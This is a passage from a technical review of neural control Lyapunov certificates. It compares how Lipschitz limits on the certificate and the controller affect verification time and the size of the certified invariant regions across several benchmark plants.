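Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, ran the most direct test of the certificate's Lipschitz constant. They built the certificate V and the policy from layers that cannot exceed a chosen Lipschitz limit, then trained V with two or three limits on each of six plants, using four random seeds per limit.

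Each proof shows that a sublevel set of V is invariant under bounded disturbances and that trajectories starting in it settle near the equilibrium. Checking that V decreases is usually the slowest part. The table gives the average time for this check on a GPU.

| Plant | State variables | Limits on V | Time for the decrease check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 1, 2, 4 | 0.72, 0.73, 0.71 seconds |
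| Path-following vehicle | 2 | 1, 2, 4 | 1.92, 1.91, 1.92 seconds |
| Third-order system | 3 | 2.5, 5, 10 | 1.26, 1.29, 1.21 seconds |
| Cartpole | 4 | 1, 2, 4 | 11, 15, 18 seconds |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 0.5, 1 | 293, 506 seconds |
| Robot arm | 8 | 0.5, 1 | 5.1, 9.5 hours |

All four runs succeeded at every limit, although four runs are too few to rule out a moderate effect on the success rate.

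The limit on the Lipschitz constant made no clear difference to proof time with two or three state variables. Doubling the limit raised the time by a factor of 1.7 on the quadrotor and 1.9 on the robot arm, far less than the worst-case factors of 64 and 256 for a plain grid.

One reason is that, besides Lipschitz constants, the program computes the slope at the centre of each cell and bounds how fast that slope can change. In the running example, h is −0.038 at the centre of the cell of radius 0.02 around x = 0.96. With L = 3.5, h could rise by 0.07 within the cell, so the grid test fails. But the slope at the centre is 0.92 and the second derivative is 2, so h can rise by at most 0.92 × 0.02 + 0.02², or about 0.019. The cell passes for both gains, k = 2 and k = 20, because h is the same function there.

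Wei and colleagues also ran their program with Lipschitz constants alone. On the pendulum, this was faster, at 0.17 seconds compared with 0.71, because each cell needed less computation. On the cartpole, it hadn't finished after four hours, while the full method, which also uses slopes, took 13 seconds. In the worst case, the number of cells grows as the nth power of the Lipschitz constant when the program uses Lipschitz constants alone, but only as the (n/2)th power of the bound on second derivatives with the full method.

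Part of the time saved by a smaller Lipschitz limit may come from a less precise proof. The program can stop once its upper and lower bounds are within one millionth of each other. Scaling V down makes this fixed tolerance larger relative to V, so the program can stop sooner. Wei and colleagues therefore advise against very small limits, which also flatten V and make it harder to train.

### The size of the regions

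Wei and colleagues report the size of each invariant region as a share of the box of states used for training. They compare their results with those of a linear quadratic regulator and Neural Lyapunov Control, an earlier training method that didn't finish in a reasonable time on plants with four or more state variables.

| Plant | Linear regulator | Neural Lyapunov Control | Wei and colleagues, two to four layers |
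|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 23% | 29% | 72% to 75% |
| Path-following vehicle | 51% | 44% | 62% to 64% |
| Third-order system | 0.1% | 2.6% | 40% to 42% |
| Cartpole | 0.2% | – | 5.4% |
| Two-link arm | 9% | – | 21% to 24% |

None of these percentages is a coverage ratio, and each method has its own controller. The ranges in the last column come from changing the number of layers in V, so they don't show how the Lipschitz limit affects the size of the region.

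For a ring of linked variables, the share fell from 87% with two variables to 30% with four, 6.1% with six and 0.85% with eight. The largest ball that fits in the same box would fill 79%, 31%, 8.1% and 1.6% of it, respectively. Much of the decline could therefore occur because rounded sublevel sets fill less of a box in higher dimensions.

How a network enforces its limit also matters. Wei and colleagues compared three types of layer that guaranteed the same overall limit. Spectral normalisation keeps the norm of every weight matrix at 1, and orthogonal layers are stricter. Sandwich layers use two weight matrices whose norms can multiply to as much as 2, but link them so that the layer can't enlarge a change in its input. Sandwich layers therefore allow some networks that would be rejected based on the product of their layer norms, as the clipped policy in the running example would be.

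On the pendulum, the average certified region filled 74% of the box with sandwich layers, 61% with orthogonal layers and 60% with spectral normalisation. Enforcing the Lipschitz limit more strictly than necessary can therefore shrink the certified region, although retraining may also have contributed to the difference. On the cartpole, the region filled between 5.3% and 5.4% of the box with all three layer types.

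### A lower limit can change the shape of the set

Constraining the certificate can also enlarge the certified set by changing the certificate's shape. Ledesma Martin and Pauli tested this by varying ν, the upper limit on how much the inner network of their Polyak-Łojasiewicz certificate can stretch distances. They kept the lower limit, μ, at 0.5 and raised ν from 1 to 16, training once for each value and leaving the policy's Lipschitz constant unconstrained.

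A sublevel set of this V can reach at most ν/μ times as far from the equilibrium in one direction as in another. That ratio is 2 when ν is 1 and 32 when ν is 16, so the larger ν allows much longer and thinner sets. The table shows the certified areas after the program expanded the verified box, and each area's share of that box.

| Upper limit ν | Pendulum, area | Pendulum, share of box | Vehicle, area | Vehicle, share of box |
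|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,511 | 48% | 27.1 | 42% |
| 2 | 558 | 26% | 19.5 | 31% |
| 4 | 494 | 18% | 12.8 | 36% |
| 8 | 464 | 16% | 17.7 | 28% |
| 16 | 232 | 12% | 18.8 | 29% |

On the pendulum, the area fell at every step, mostly because of a poorer fit to the box. The final boxes ranged only from ±22 to ±28, which can't explain a 6.5-fold difference in area.

In their main experiment, five pendulum runs with the same ν = 2 gave areas with a standard deviation of 252 and a maximum of 1,040. The area of 1,511 for ν = 1 is well above that maximum, but the differences between 558, 494 and 464 could easily be due to chance. On the vehicle, the standard deviation was 8.1, so the uneven results in the table don't establish a trend.

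A stricter Lipschitz limit didn't always make the proof easier to find either. The pendulum run with ν = 1 needed three rounds of training and verification, while the others needed one. On the vehicle, the run with ν = 16 took two rounds and 867 seconds of joint training and verification, while the others took about 50 seconds. Ledesma Martin and Pauli warn that a limit that is too strict may prevent the network from learning a valid V. Their verifier also represents each ReLU exactly, so it doesn't need a margin based on the Lipschitz constant.

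### The controller's constant on its own

None of these studies isolates the effect of the controller's Lipschitz constant. Wang and colleagues changed the whole distillation method, Schwan and colleagues changed the size of the network, and Ledesma Martin and Pauli limited only the certificate. Wei and colleagues could have varied the limit on the policy, but they used a single value for each plant.

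They chose that value to match or slightly exceed the gain of a linear regulator, which is at most 84 for the cartpole and 24 for the quadrotor. A much lower limit would stop the policy from matching the regulator even near the equilibrium. As the running example showed, a policy that is too gentle can also lose almost its entire safe region, which makes an easier proof useless.

The formulas that Wei and colleagues use suggest that the policy's Lipschitz constant could affect verification more than the certificate's does. The certificate V is smooth, so the program can compute its slope at the centre of each cell, and the remaining error shrinks with the square of the cell's radius. The policy is a ReLU network, which has kinks, so the program has to use its Lipschitz constant. Halving a cell's radius therefore only halves the error from the policy, while it cuts the error from V to a quarter.

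Two experiments could test this. The first is to train policies with different Lipschitz limits on the same plant, keep the limit on V fixed, and estimate each policy's true safe region by simulation. Some of the limits should be too low, to show where the true region begins to shrink. The second is to verify one policy twice with the same V, once using the product of its layer norms and once using a tighter Lipschitz bound. The closed loop would be identical both times, so any difference in the certified set would come from the bound.
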